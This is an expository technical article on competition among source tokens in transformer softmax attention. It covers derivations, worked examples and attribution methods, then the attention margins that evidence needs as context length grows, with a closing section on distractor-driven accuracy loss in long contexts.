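# Competition among source tokens in softmax attention

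## How the softmax ties source tokens together

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current large language models. It processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and moves information between them through attention. At each position, an attention head gives that token and every earlier one a weight between 0 and 1, then combines information from those tokens in proportion to their weights. The weights always sum to one, so when one token's weight rises, the total weight of the others must fall, even if nothing about those tokens has changed. This effect is called competition among source tokens, which are the tokens a head reads. It results from the softmax, the formula that produces the weights. Competition matters both for tracing a model's answer back to the part of the text it came from and for understanding why a model can miss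 a fact surrounded by irrelevant text.

### What an attention head computes

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation, and most language models now use a simplified version of it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes that version in a way that makes the role of attention easy to see. Each token position has a vector, or list of numbers, called the residual stream. It starts as an embedding, a vector that stands for the token itself, and each layer adds its output to it. The residual stream has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

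Two kinds of layer add to the residual stream. Multi-layer perceptrons work on each position separately, while attention layers carry information between positions. An attention layer contains several heads that run in parallel, and their outputs are added together in the stream. The original transformer had eight heads per layer, each working with vectors of 64 numbers.

For one head at one query position, the position at which the head collects information, the computation goes as follows.

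1. The head multiplies the residual stream at the query position by a learned matrix. The result is the query, $q$.
2. It multiplies the residual stream at each source token $j$ by two other learned matrices. One gives the key, $k_j$, which the head compares with the query. The other gives the value, $v_j$, which is the content the head can copy from that token.
3. It takes the dot product of the query with each key and divides by the square root of the key's length, $d_k$. This is the attention score, $s_j = q \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k}$.
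4. The softmax turns the scores into attention weights $a_j$.
5. The head adds up the values in proportion to their weights, $\sum_j a_j v_j$, and a last matrix maps the sum back into the residual stream.

Tokens after the query position do not compete for attention, because the model sets their scores to minus infinity before the softmax, which gives them a weight of exactly zero.

Elhage and colleagues divide these steps into two circuits. The query-key circuit determines a head's attention weights, and the output-value circuit determines what the head copies from a token it attends to. One of their examples shows how this separation can cause errors. Suppose a head in a one-layer model raises the probability of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at". In both cases the head attends to "keep", and what it copies from "keep" makes both "mind" and "bay" more likely. The head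 must therefore also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in their small models.

Source tokens compete in the query-key circuit, at the step where the softmax turns scores into weights. Each token's score depends only on its own key and the query, but its weight also depends on the scores of all the other source tokens.

### Four tokens

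The softmax exponentiates every score and divides by the total:

$$a_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

All source tokens at a given query position share the same softmax denominator, which is the sum of their exponentiated scores. One token's score affects another token's attention weight only through this sum.

Suppose four source tokens A, B, C and D have scores 3, 2, 0 and 0. B's score then rises to 4 while the other scores stay the same.

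| Token | Score | Exponential | Weight | Score after the change | Exponential | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 20.09 | 0.681 | 3 | 20.09 | 0.262 |
| B | 2 | 7.39 | 0.251 | 4 | 54.60 | 0.712 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.034 | 0 | 1 | 0.013 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0.034 | 0 | 1 | 0.013 |
| Sum | | 29.47 | 1 | | 76.68 | 1 |

A's weight drops from 0.68 to 0.26 even though its key, its score and the query are unchanged. The whole drop comes from the denominator, which grew from 29.47 to 76.68. In this report, "inhibition through the denominator" means lowering one token's weight by raising another token's score.

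The softmax also creates competition outside language models. Gao and Pavel (2017), in *On the Properties of the Softmax Function with Application in Game Theory*, trace the function to Luce and mostly credit Bridle with the name. They also note that other writers have compared its behaviour to lateral inhibition, in which active nerve cells damp their neighbours. Students of machine learning usually meet the softmax in classifiers, where it turns scores for several classes into probabilities. According to the University of Edinburgh's *softmax regression* notes, the normalization makes the classes compete, so a feature with a large positive coefficient for one class need not favour that class, because another class may have a larger coefficient.

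### How strongly one score moves another weight

The example changed one score by a large amount. For small changes there is an exact rate, and the derivation is short. Write $Z$ for the denominator, so that $a_i = e^{s_i}/Z$. A small rise in $s_j$ increases $Z$ at the rate $e^{s_j}$. If $i$ and $j$ are different tokens, the numerator of $a_i$ stays fixed and only the denominator grows:

$$\frac{\partial a_i}{\partial s_j} = -\frac{e^{s_i}\,e^{s_j}}{Z^2} = -a_i a_j \qquad (i \neq j)$$

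If $i$ and $j$ are the same token, the numerator grows as well, which adds a term $e^{s_i}/Z = a_i$:

$$\frac{\partial a_i}{\partial s_i} = a_i - a_i^2 = a_i(1 - a_i)$$

Raising one token's score lowers every other token's weight, at a rate equal to the product of the two tokens' weights. In the original example, raising A's score lowers B's weight at a rate of 0.68 × 0.25, or about 0.17 per unit of score, and raising B's score lowers A's weight at the same rate. For A and C the rate is only 0.02, because C has so little weight.

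When a token's score rises, it takes weight from the other tokens in proportion to the weight they hold, so the one with the most weight loses the most. When B's score rises, for example, B gains weight at a rate of about 0.188, of which 0.171 (91%) comes from A and less than 0.009 from each of C and D.

These are local rates, however, and they mislead for large changes. Raise C's score from 0 to 4 in the original example. At the starting rate of 0.023 per unit, A should lose about 0.09. It actually loses 0.44, because C's weight, and with it C's power to inhibit, grows along the way. The exact expression for a rise of $\delta$ in token $j$'s score is

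$$a_i^{\text{new}} = \frac{a_i}{1 + a_j(e^{\delta} - 1)} \qquad (i \neq j)$$

A low weight is thus weak evidence that a token is harmless. It reflects how much the token matters now, but is little help in predicting what would happen if the token's key matched the query better.

The rates also shrink at the other extreme. If one token holds 0.99 of the weight, its own rate is 0.99 × 0.01, about 0.01, and no other token can change its weight faster than that. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that long query and key vectors would cause this problem in training. If the $d_k$ entries of each vector are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product has variance $d_k$, so longer vectors produce larger scores and push the softmax into regions where its gradients are tiny. They therefore divide the dot product by $\sqrt{d_k}$.

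### Two things that leave the competition unchanged

Divide one weight by another and the denominator cancels:

$$\frac{a_i}{a_j} = e^{s_i - s_j}$$

The ratio of two weights depends only on the scores of those two tokens. A has 20 times the weight of C both before and after B's rise, although both weights shrink. In choice theory, this property is called independence of irrelevant alternatives. A new or newly prominent token can shrink the weights of two others but cannot reverse their order, provided their own scores don't change. The formulas describe one head with its scores given. In a model with many layers, a change in the text can shift many scores at once, because earlier heads write into the residual stream from which later heads compute their queries and keys.

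Adding a constant $c$ to every score also leaves the weights unchanged, because it multiplies each exponential and the denominator by $e^c$. The attention weights therefore depend only on the differences between scores, as *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* (2024) notes. A common shift is also the only change to the scores that leaves every weight the same, as *Can a Learner Regret Using a No-Regret Algorithm?* (2026) notes in its review of the softmax. Multiplying the scores, however, scales their differences. Doubling them in the example, to 6, 4, 0 and 0, doubles every difference and raises A's weight from 0.68 to 0.88.

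Real transformers allow a direct test of the shift, because many add a learned constant vector, a bias, to every key. At a given query position, this adds the dot product of the query and the bias to every score, so the bias should have no effect. Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür (2023), in *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention*, replaced all the key biases in trained models with random numbers between −5 and 5. The accuracy of a RoBERTa-large model that classifies the sentiment of sentences stayed at 0.9644. Randomizing the query biases in the same way reduced it to 0.7007. Each token has its own key, so changing a query bias adds a different amount to each token's score and changes the differences between scores. Namazifar and colleagues also trained a small GPT-2 with and without key biases and found no significant difference in loss (2.9251 with them, 2.9250 without). *Multi-Head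 Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) treats the redundancy of key biases as a basic result for any softmax attention head.

Adding the same constant to every score leaves the softmax weights unchanged, so raising one token's score has the same effect on the weights as lowering all the others by the same amount. For example, raising B's score by 2 changes the scores from 3, 2, 0, 0 to 3, 4, 0, 0, while lowering the other three by 2 gives 1, 2, −2, −2. These two sets of scores differ by a constant, so "B was boosted" and "all the others were suppressed" describe the same weights. An experimenter who records the scores can tell the two cases apart, and may have good reason to care which one a model's parameters produce, but the difference cannot affect later parts of the network through this head's weights. A token's score therefore does not explain its weight without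 the scores of the other source tokens.

### Evidence and distractors

In many tasks, the answer is in one part of the text, called the evidence. Four terms describe what can happen to the evidence.

- A **distractor** is a source token or passage that does not hold the answer but takes attention weight.
- The **margin** is the score of the evidence minus the score of a competing token. If A is the evidence in the example, its margin over B goes from 1 to −1.
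- **Dilution** is the fall in the evidence's weight caused by growth of the rest of the denominator, whether one distractor's score rises or many weak distractors arrive as the text gets longer.
- An **attention sink** is a token, usually the first in the text, that takes much weight while contributing little content.

A source token can receive a large weight without being important, as attention sinks show. The weights sum to one even when no source token is relevant, so the head must still distribute all of its weight among them. The effect of a shift in weight on the head's output also depends on the tokens' values.

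Per-token attributions give each source token its own part of a head's output or of the model's answer, so they can miss how tokens affect one another's attention weights. They are commonly computed with frozen attention, which treats the weights for a given input as constants and so makes the head linear in its values. Elhage and colleagues found this very useful for reading small models, but noted that the weights technically depend on all the available source tokens. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) try to recover what freezing leaves out, but acknowledge that explaining scores is still not the same as explaining weights. An explanation of why a head attended to one position may also need to cover why it did not attend to the others.

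Irrelevant text may harm retrieval by drawing attention away from the evidence. Every exponential in the softmax is positive, so if the existing scores stay fixed, each added token reduces the evidence's share of the attention weight. Experiments are needed to determine whether this loss is large enough to change an answer, and whether irrelevant text does harm in some other way, such as through misleading content or the length of the input.

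## What each token contributes to a head's output

An attention head's output is a sum with one term for each source token:

$$o = \sum_j a_j v_j$$

A simple way to divide credit for a head's output is to assign token $k$ its weight times its value, $a_k v_k$, called its naive term. The naive terms add up exactly to the output, and each contains only one token's value. But the tokens compete for weight, so removing token $k$ or changing its score also changes the other terms.

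### Excluding a token and changing its score

Suppose the head could not read token $k$ at all. The softmax would then run over the remaining tokens. The ratios between their weights stay the same, so each weight grows by the factor $1/(1-a_k)$. The output without token $k$ is

$$o_{-k} = \frac{o - a_k v_k}{1 - a_k}$$

Solving for $o$ gives $o = a_k v_k + (1-a_k)\,o_{-k}$, and subtracting $o_{-k}$ from both sides gives the difference that token $k$ makes:

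$$o - o_{-k} = a_k\,(v_k - o_{-k})$$

Token $k$ moves the output from $o_{-k}$, the weighted average of the other tokens' values, a fraction $a_k$ of the way towards its own value. If its value equals $o_{-k}$, it doesn't change the output, however much weight it has. If its value is zero, it shrinks the output that the other tokens would produce without it.

For a small change in the score, the rates from the previous section give

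$$\frac{\partial o}{\partial s_k} = a_k(1-a_k)\,v_k - \sum_{j \neq k} a_k a_j v_j = a_k\,(v_k - o)$$

This score gradient compares the token's value with the current output, which already includes the token, while exclusion compares it with the output computed from the other tokens. The exclusion effect equals the score gradient divided by $1-a_k$, so the two are nearly equal unless the token has a large weight. Raising every score by the same amount doesn't change the output, so the score gradients of all the source tokens sum to zero and cannot divide the output into shares.

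The naive term differs from the exclusion effect by $a_k o_{-k}$, which comes from competition. A language model caches the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them, and eviction methods save memory by deleting the entries whose removal should change the output least. *LongFlow* (2026) approximates the true change with the naive term. If no value vector is longer than $V$, the omitted part is at most $a_k V$ long, so the error is small when the token's weight is small. Other eviction methods use the exact formula. *CAOTE* (2025) gives an example in which including the values changes which token is best to delete, and *Monte Carlo Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* (2026) concludes that a token matters only if it has appreciable weight and a value that differs from the current output.

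### A sink, the evidence and a distractor

Suppose a head attends to three source tokens and, for simplicity, each token's value is a single number measuring how strongly it favours the correct answer. An attention sink has weight 0.6 and value 0, the evidence has weight 0.3 and value 1, and a distractor has weight 0.1 and value −1. The output is 0 + 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2.

| Token | Weight | Value | Naive term | Output without the token | Exclusion effect | Score gradient |
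|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sink | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | −0.300 | −0.12 |
| Evidence | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | −0.143 | 0.343 | 0.24 |
| Distractor | 0.1 | −1 | −0.1 | 0.333 | −0.133 | −0.12 |
| Sum | 1 | | 0.2 | | −0.090 | 0 |

The sink's naive term is zero, but removing the sink raises the output from 0.2 to 0.5. The evidence and the distractor then share all the weight, 0.75 to 0.25, and the output is the difference between their weights. By this measure, the sink lowers the output more than twice as much as the distractor does, although only the distractor's value favours a wrong answer.

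A slight rise in the score of either the sink or the distractor lowers the output at the same rate, 0.12 per unit. Their exclusion effects differ because removing the sink frees 0.6 of the attention weight, while removing the distractor frees only 0.1. The score gradient is useful for estimating the effect of a small change to a token's key, and the exclusion effect shows what would happen if the token were absent.

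A higher output from this head does not necessarily help the model, because the later layers were trained with the sink in place. *Lost in the Middle* (2025) reports that in GPT-2 small, disrupting attention to the first token lowered recall across the whole input, whereas disruption at other positions lowered it only nearby. A token with little content can therefore affect everything the model retrieves, but a test of the whole model's recall cannot show how much of the damage comes from the softmax denominator of any one head.

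### Excluding two tokens together

Excluding both the sink and the distractor gives the evidence all the weight and raises the output by 0.8, to 1.0. The two separate exclusions raise the output by 0.3 and 0.133, which add up to 0.433, just over half of the joint effect.

Zhang, Gurses and colleagues (2026), in *DropKV*, derive a formula for any set of excluded tokens that shows where the missing part comes from. For a set $J$ with total weight $P_J$, the change in the output is

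$$o_{-J} - o = \frac{\sum_{i \in J} a_i\,(o - v_i)}{1 - P_J}$$

The sink and the distractor each add 0.12 to the numerator, for a total of 0.24, but the denominators don't add, because each is the weight left after the exclusion. Excluding the sink alone gives 0.12/0.4 = 0.3, excluding the distractor alone gives 0.12/0.9 ≈ 0.13, and excluding both gives 0.24/0.3 = 0.8. The remaining weights grow more when the excluded tokens held more weight, so each exclusion magnifies the effect of the next.

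These interactions make it hard to choose the best tokens to delete. Zhang and colleagues show that finding the $k$ tokens whose joint removal disturbs the output least is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently. They score each token separately, ignoring interactions, and prove that the resulting disturbance is within a constant factor of the minimum under two conditions. Every candidate for deletion must have little attention weight, and the differences between the output and the candidates' values must point in broadly similar directions, so that they don't cancel. In brute-force checks on small sets of candidates in three long-context models, the chosen set disturbed the output at most 1.16 times as much as the best set in the median case, and at most 1.43 times at the 95th percentile.

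That is good evidence that one score per token can work for removing tokens with low weights. It is much weaker evidence that one score can work for explaining an answer, because the tokens of interest there often have high weights.

### Masking before the softmax or zeroing after it

Experimenters remove tokens from attention in two ways. Masking sets a token's score to minus infinity before the softmax, as the model does for tokens after the query position. The softmax then redistributes the removed token's weight among the other tokens, so masking produces the exclusion effect. Zeroing sets the token's weight to zero after the softmax and leaves the other weights unchanged. The weights then sum to less than one, and zeroing subtracts exactly the naive term from the output. Setting the token's value vector to zero has the same effect on the head's output.

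In the example, masking the sink raises the output to 0.5, while zeroing it leaves the output unchanged. Zeroing the distractor gives 0.3, and so does zeroing both the distractor and the sink, because the effects of zeroing always add within a head. Masking the evidence lowers the output to −0.14, and zeroing it lowers the output to −0.1. These two results are close because masking moves most of the evidence's weight to the sink, whose value is zero.

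The best-known attention-knockout study, *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023), examined how a model completes a sentence such as "Beats Music is owned by". It used about 1,200 sentences that GPT-2 completed correctly and about as many for GPT-J, a larger model. Geva and colleagues used masking to block the last position from attending to chosen earlier tokens over several neighbouring layers, then measured how far the probability of the model's original prediction fell. Blocking the subject tokens, here "Beats Music", reduced it by up to 60% in the middle and upper layers. Blocking the other earlier tokens reduced it by 35% to 45%, with the effect peaking in earlier layers. Geva and colleagues conclude that information about the relation (here, ownership) reaches the last position before information about the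 subject.

Geva and colleagues describe knockout as zeroing out attention edges, but their equation sets mask entries to minus infinity before the softmax. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) also uses minus infinity. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025) instead describes the method of Geva and colleagues as zeroing the attention weights, which would be a different experiment if followed literally.

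Masking the subject can lower the probability both because the last position loses the subject's values and because it reads more from every remaining token. If most of the remaining weight is on a sink with a small value, the second effect is minor, as it is for the evidence in the example. The large drops therefore probably reflect lost subject information, but masking alone cannot measure how much of each drop comes from that loss.

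*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) uses Value Zeroing, which sets one token's value vector to zero and keeps the attention weights. The argument for this method is that changing a token's input representation also changes queries and keys, so the altered model no longer attends as it did to the original text. Value Zeroing avoids this but leaves out competition within the layer. It measures what a token's content adds at the given weights, whereas masking measures what the head would produce if the token could not compete.

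Zeroing a token's value and masking its score can have very different effects. *Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests both on the start token of a robot-control model's input, with the robot running simulated kitchen tasks. The start token is a sink that gets more weight than either the image tokens or the language tokens in 12 of 18 layers, and its value vector is small. Zeroing its value changed the planned movements by a median of 0.238 on a normalized scale, while masking its score changed them by only 0.036. Zeroing raised the number of successful attempts from 107 to 140 out of 250. Masking raised it to 116, a gain small enough to be chance.

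Masking alone suggests that the start token hardly matters, but zeroing its value suggests that the value matters a good deal and even hurts performance. Zeroing has the larger effect here, whereas masking the sink has the larger effect in the three-token example. Zheng and colleagues do not establish why zeroing improves performance. They found the improvement in a single trained model, and the gain was smaller, at 6 points, when they repeated the test.

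An identity from Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026), in *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition*, shows when a head behaves in each way. Let $M$ be the total weight of the tokens that stay, $\mu_S$ the weighted average of their values, and $\mu_T$ the weighted average of the removed values. Then the original output exceeds the new one by

$$\text{zeroing: } (1-M)\,\mu_T \qquad\qquad \text{masking: } (1-M)\,(\mu_T - \mu_S)$$

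Masking tokens changes the output less than setting their values to zero does when the removed values are closer to the average of the remaining values than to zero. A sink with a small but nonzero value can meet this condition if the other values largely cancel out. In a model with many layers, though, the formula for one head is not enough to determine what the robot does.

The identity also shows that zeroing has a weakness, because its result depends on where zero lies. Adding 1 to every value in the three-token example raises the output by 1, since the weights sum to one, and leaves every exclusion effect unchanged. But the sink's naive term rises from 0 to 0.6. A bias vector that a model adds to all its values can produce such a shift.

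The number of tokens a model seems to need depends on how the others are removed. Mudarisov and colleagues kept only the tokens with the highest weights at every head, layer and query position, and looked for the smallest number that held the model's loss within a set tolerance. Rescaling the kept weights to sum to one, as masking does, could substantially reduce that number. For example, if all the values were identical, one token with rescaled weight would reproduce the output exactly, while zeroing the other weights without rescaling would require keeping nearly all the weight.

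### Additive credit and Shapley values

*Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues, 2024) proves a limit on additive models, which give each token a fixed amount and add the amounts up. In a text that repeats one word, every copy has the same value. Since the weights sum to one, the head's output equals that value however many times the word occurs. An additive model's output would change with every copy, unless the word's amount is zero. The proof leaves out position embeddings, which tell a model where each token is, so Leemann and colleagues also trained ordinary transformers with position embeddings on artificial texts in which the words' contributions did add up. On repetitions of the word "perfect", the models' outputs stayed almost constant.

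This result rules out an additive formula that holds for all texts, but there may still be a fair way to divide up the output for one particular text. The usual candidate is the Shapley value, from cooperative game theory. It adds the tokens one at a time, records how much the output changes when token $k$ joins, and averages this change over all possible orders. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, describe its advantages. A token that never changes the result gets no credit, two tokens that always make the same change get equal credit, and the credits sum to the full result. Excluding one token from the full text measures only its effect when it joins last. If two tokens carry the same necessary information and either one is enough, excluding each one alone gives both zero credit, while the Shapley value splits the credit equally.

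The three-token example needs the output for every subset, with the softmax running over the tokens present.

| Tokens present | Output |
|---|---|
| Sink | 0 |
| Evidence | 1 |
| Distractor | −1 |
| Sink and evidence | 0.333 |
| Sink and distractor | −0.143 |
| Evidence and distractor | 0.5 |
| All three | 0.2 |

The softmax is undefined when there are no tokens, so the usual convention sets the output to zero in that case. The three tokens can be added in six orders. The evidence comes first in two of them and adds 1 each time. It adds 0.333 when only the sink is already present, 1.5 when only the distractor is, and 0.343 in each of the two orders where it comes last. Its credit is the average over the six orders, 0.753. The same calculation gives −0.485 for the distractor and −0.068 for the sink, and the three credits sum to 0.2.

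The sink's credit is close to zero because it averages large effects that cancel. The sink lowers the output by 0.667 when it joins the evidence alone, raises it by 0.857 when it joins the distractor alone, and lowers it by 0.3 when it joins both, which is the only case that involves the full text. More than two thirds of the distractor's credit comes from orders in which it joins first and is the only token the head can read, which never happens in the text under study.

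Each token's credit also depends on the convention for the empty set. Adding 1 to every value raises the output of every subset in the table by 1 but leaves the empty result at zero. Each token's credit then rises by 1/3, so the sink's goes from −0.07 to 0.27, although no exclusion effect has changed.

Shapley values can also miss competition altogether. If the attention weights are frozen, a subset's output is the sum of its naive terms, so a token makes the same difference in every order and its Shapley value equals its naive term. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) notes a similar result for one way of building Shapley values from attention, which only rescales the input scores. Averaging over orders captures competition only if the softmax is recomputed for every subset. There are $2^n$ subsets of $n$ tokens, so exact values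 are impractical to compute for long texts unless the game has special structure, and practical methods usually sample orders instead.

Leemann and colleagues assign each token two numbers instead of one: a value and an importance. The importance acts as an attention score, and a softmax over the importances gives the weights for combining the values. When they removed up to ten random tokens from a text, this description predicted the model's output with up to 70% less error than the closest competing method. For users who want one ranking, they also derive the score gradient, $a_k(v_k - o)$, but drop the $o$ and rank tokens by a quantity proportional to $a_k v_k$. In general, dropping $o$ is valid only if the output is zero. In the three-token example, it changes the sink's ranking score from −0.12, the same as the distractor's, to 0.

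## How large a margin the evidence needs as the context grows

As a context grows, the evidence needs a larger margin to keep the same weight. How much larger depends on how its competitors score.

### Equal competitors

Suppose one evidence token competes with $N-1$ other source tokens, and its margin over each of them is $\Delta$. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax by the evidence's exponential gives its weight:

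$$a = \frac{1}{1 + (N-1)e^{-\Delta}}$$

With a margin of 5, the evidence has about 148 times the weight of any one competitor, but its share of the total weight is only 0.60 at $N = 100$, 0.015 at $N = 10{,}000$ and 0.001 at $N = 128{,}000$.

The odds $a/(1-a)$ equal $e^{\Delta}/(N-1)$, so doubling the number of competitors halves the odds, and raising the margin by $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ restores them (logarithms here are natural). Solving for the margin gives

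$$\Delta = \log(N-1) + \log\frac{a}{1-a}$$

For the evidence to receive half the attention weight, the last term is zero and the margin must be about $\log N$, which is 4.6, 9.2 and 11.8 at the three lengths. To receive nine tenths of the weight, the evidence needs a margin 2.2 larger at any length.

A head with a larger margin than it needs loses much less attention on the evidence than these figures suggest. If a head gives the evidence 0.99 of its weight among 4,096 tokens, its margin is 12.9, and the same margin still gives the evidence 0.76 at 128,000 tokens. Over the same increase in context, a head that starts by giving the evidence 0.60 falls to 0.05.

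Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Let's (not) just put things in Context*, derive two bounds from the formula for competitors with unequal scores. If the evidence leads every competitor by at least $\Delta$, its weight is at least the value above, because the weight is lowest when every competitor trails by exactly $\Delta$. If $m$ competitors score within $\Delta$ of the evidence, its weight is at most $1/(1 + me^{-\Delta})$, whatever the rest of the text contains. The evidence's weight therefore tends to zero as the text grows if a constant fraction of the tokens stay within a fixed distance of the evidence's score.

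Evidence often spans several tokens. If $k$ evidence tokens share the same score, the margin they need to get half the weight falls by about $\log k$, so 20 evidence tokens among 10,000 need a margin of 6.2, while a single one needs 9.2. For any fixed $k$, the margin must still grow logarithmically with context length, as *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) shows.

### The largest rival and the sum of all rivals

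Now suppose the competitors' scores are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Because the mean is 0, the evidence's score equals its lead over the average competitor.

To get more weight than any single competitor, the evidence must beat the largest of them. The chance that a normal variable exceeds $t$ falls roughly as $e^{-t^2/2}$, so about one of $N$ competitors exceeds $t$ when $Ne^{-t^2/2} = 1$, or $t = \sqrt{2\log N}$. At $N = 10{,}000$ this is 4.3. (It is a slight overestimate, since the expected maximum is nearer 3.9.)

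To get half the weight, the evidence must match the sum of all the exponentials. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, derive the score it needs for a weight $p$ when there are many independent competitors:

$$s \approx \log N + \log \mathbb{E}[e^{X}] + \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Here $X$ is the score of a random competitor. For the normal distribution above, $\log \mathbb{E}[e^{X}]$ is 0.5, so the evidence token needs a score of 9.7 to get half the weight at $N = 10{,}000$.

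| Source tokens | Score to match the largest rival, $\sqrt{2\log N}$ | Evidence's weight at that score | Score for half the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0 | 0.11 | 5.1 |
| 10,000 | 4.3 | 0.004 | 9.7 |
| 128,000 | 4.8 | 0.0006 | 12.3 |

At $N = 10{,}000$, a competitor with a score of 3.9 adds about 50 to a sum of roughly 16,500. About 95% of the sum comes from the thousands of tokens with scores between −1 and 3, each of which adds very little. Evidence can therefore have the highest score in the text and still receive less than 1% of the weight.

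If the scores have standard deviation $\sigma$, matching the largest competing score takes a margin of about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$, and matching the sum takes about $\log N + \sigma^2/2$. The two margins are equal when $\sigma$ reaches $\sqrt{2\log N}$. Beyond that point, a few of the highest competing scores dominate the sum, and exceeding them is nearly enough. The same transition occurs in the Random Energy Model, a physics model of disordered materials, and *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* (2025) maps attention in an untrained transformer onto that model exactly.

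Some theories instead derive the factor by which a head must multiply all its scores to stay selective as the context grows. *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (2025) finds a factor of order $\sqrt{\log N}$ for independent normal scores and $\log N$ when the gaps between scores stay bounded. The smaller factor is compatible with a margin of order $\log N$ because the largest normal score is already about $\sqrt{2\log N}$, and multiplying it by another $\sqrt{2\log N}$ gives $2\log N$.

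In *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers*, Bruno, Chen and colleagues (2026) find that the factor by which a head must magnify score gaps grows much faster, as $N^{2/(d-1)}$, when the keys are random points on a sphere in $d$ dimensions. As more keys fill the sphere, some land closer to the query, so the gaps between the best matches shrink and the head must magnify them more. With $d = 5$ the factor grows as $\sqrt{N}$, and their simulations agree. No key in this model represents the evidence, and the rate describes how hard it is to separate the best match from its near neighbours. They attribute the different rates to different geometries of the competing scores, and see no conflict between the theories.

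### When scores have a ceiling

A margin cannot keep growing with $\log N$ if the scores have fixed limits. If the spread between the highest and lowest possible scores is $\delta$, no token can have more than $e^{\delta}$ times the weight of another, so every weight lies between $e^{-\delta}/N$ and $e^{\delta}/N$. All weights, including the evidence's, therefore shrink in proportion to $1/N$. In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) call this dispersion and prove that, with a finite vocabulary, it eventually happens in every transformer head that reads the whole context.

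The proof shows that the queries, keys and scores have limits that don't depend on the length of the text. A finite vocabulary gives a finite set of input vectors, which fit in a bounded region. The layers that work on each position separately are continuous functions, so they keep the vectors in a bounded region. An attention head outputs a weighted average of values, which stays within the region that the values span. The proof also assumes a fixed temperature, the number that divides every score before the softmax. Nakanishi (2025), in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, drops that assumption and makes the scaling depend on the length.

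The context length at which dispersion sets in depends on the spread, the gap between a head's highest and lowest scores, so the theorem alone does not give it. Veličković and colleagues measured the spread in two of Google's Gemma models on a code file of about 4,000 tokens. The average head in Gemma 2B had a spread of 5.69, which caps the weight of any one token at about 0.07 at that length. The largest spread in the same model was 14.78, enough in principle to give one token half the weight among 2.6 million. In Gemma 7B the largest was 32.74, enough to do the same among more than 100 trillion. The limit therefore already constrains ordinary heads at a few thousand tokens but is irrelevant to the sharpest heads at any practical length. These figures come from a single text, and the evidence's margin over a typical competitor is smaller than the spread.

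Veličković and colleagues also trained a small model with one attention head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. The head focused sharply on the right item at that size, but its weights flattened as the researchers repeatedly doubled the set. The head failed to generalize to longer inputs because training had never required the larger margin.

### A capacity bound and what it measures

In *Limitations of Normalization in Attention Mechanism*, Mudarisov, Petrova and colleagues (2025) extend the $1/N$ result beyond the softmax. It holds for any formula that applies a smooth positive function to each bounded score and divides by the total, provided the function doesn't depend on the context length. They also claim that a head can distinguish no more than about 80% of the tokens it selects.

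The definition of "distinguish" is geometric. It selects the tokens with the highest weights and sums their embeddings, each multiplied by its weight. A selected token is distinguishable if its own weighted embedding lies within a distance $r$ of this sum and those of all the unselected tokens lie outside that distance. The theorem assumes that the embeddings are spread uniformly over a sphere of radius $M$ and keep a minimum distance from one another. It bounds the expected fraction of distinguishable tokens from above and below, using $r$, $M$ and $\xi_i$, which reflects the size of the sum without token $i$.

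The 80% figure comes from measurements, not from the theorem. The measurements used the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, on passages of *War and Peace* of up to 1,024 tokens. As the number of selected tokens grew, the distinguishable fraction levelled off between 0.70 and 0.85. The theorem's upper bound fails for some values that the theorem allows. With $M = 1$, every $\xi_i = 0.1$ and $r = 2$, the fraction would have to be at least 0.95 and at most 0.80. The proof applies an inequality for unusually small distances to large ones as well.

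The measurements are valid, but they are weak evidence about retrieval. GPT-2 had no question to answer and no evidence to find, and the measure uses token embeddings instead of the values that a head passes on. The $1/N$ result does apply to long contexts, under the same condition that scores are bounded.

### An extreme-value model of context poisoning

Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026), in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, go from attention weights to the accuracy of answers. By context poisoning they mean a loss of accuracy from added text that leaves the correct answer unchanged. Their theorem assumes that the evidence's score never exceeds $\gamma$ and that $N$ distractors have independent normal scores with standard deviation $\sigma$. It also assumes that when the evidence's weight falls below a threshold $\rho$, the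 model answers correctly with probability at most $a_0$, for example by guessing. At the usual temperature, accuracy is then at most

$$a_0 + (1-a_0)\left[\Phi\!\left(\frac{\gamma + \log\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}{\sigma}\right)\right]^{N}$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. The proof needs only one strong distractor. If a distractor's score exceeds the evidence's by $\log\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}$, that distractor alone pushes the evidence's weight below $\rho$. The bracket is the chance that a given distractor stays under this level, and the power $N$ requires all of them to do so. High accuracy therefore requires $\gamma$ to grow at least as fast as $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$.

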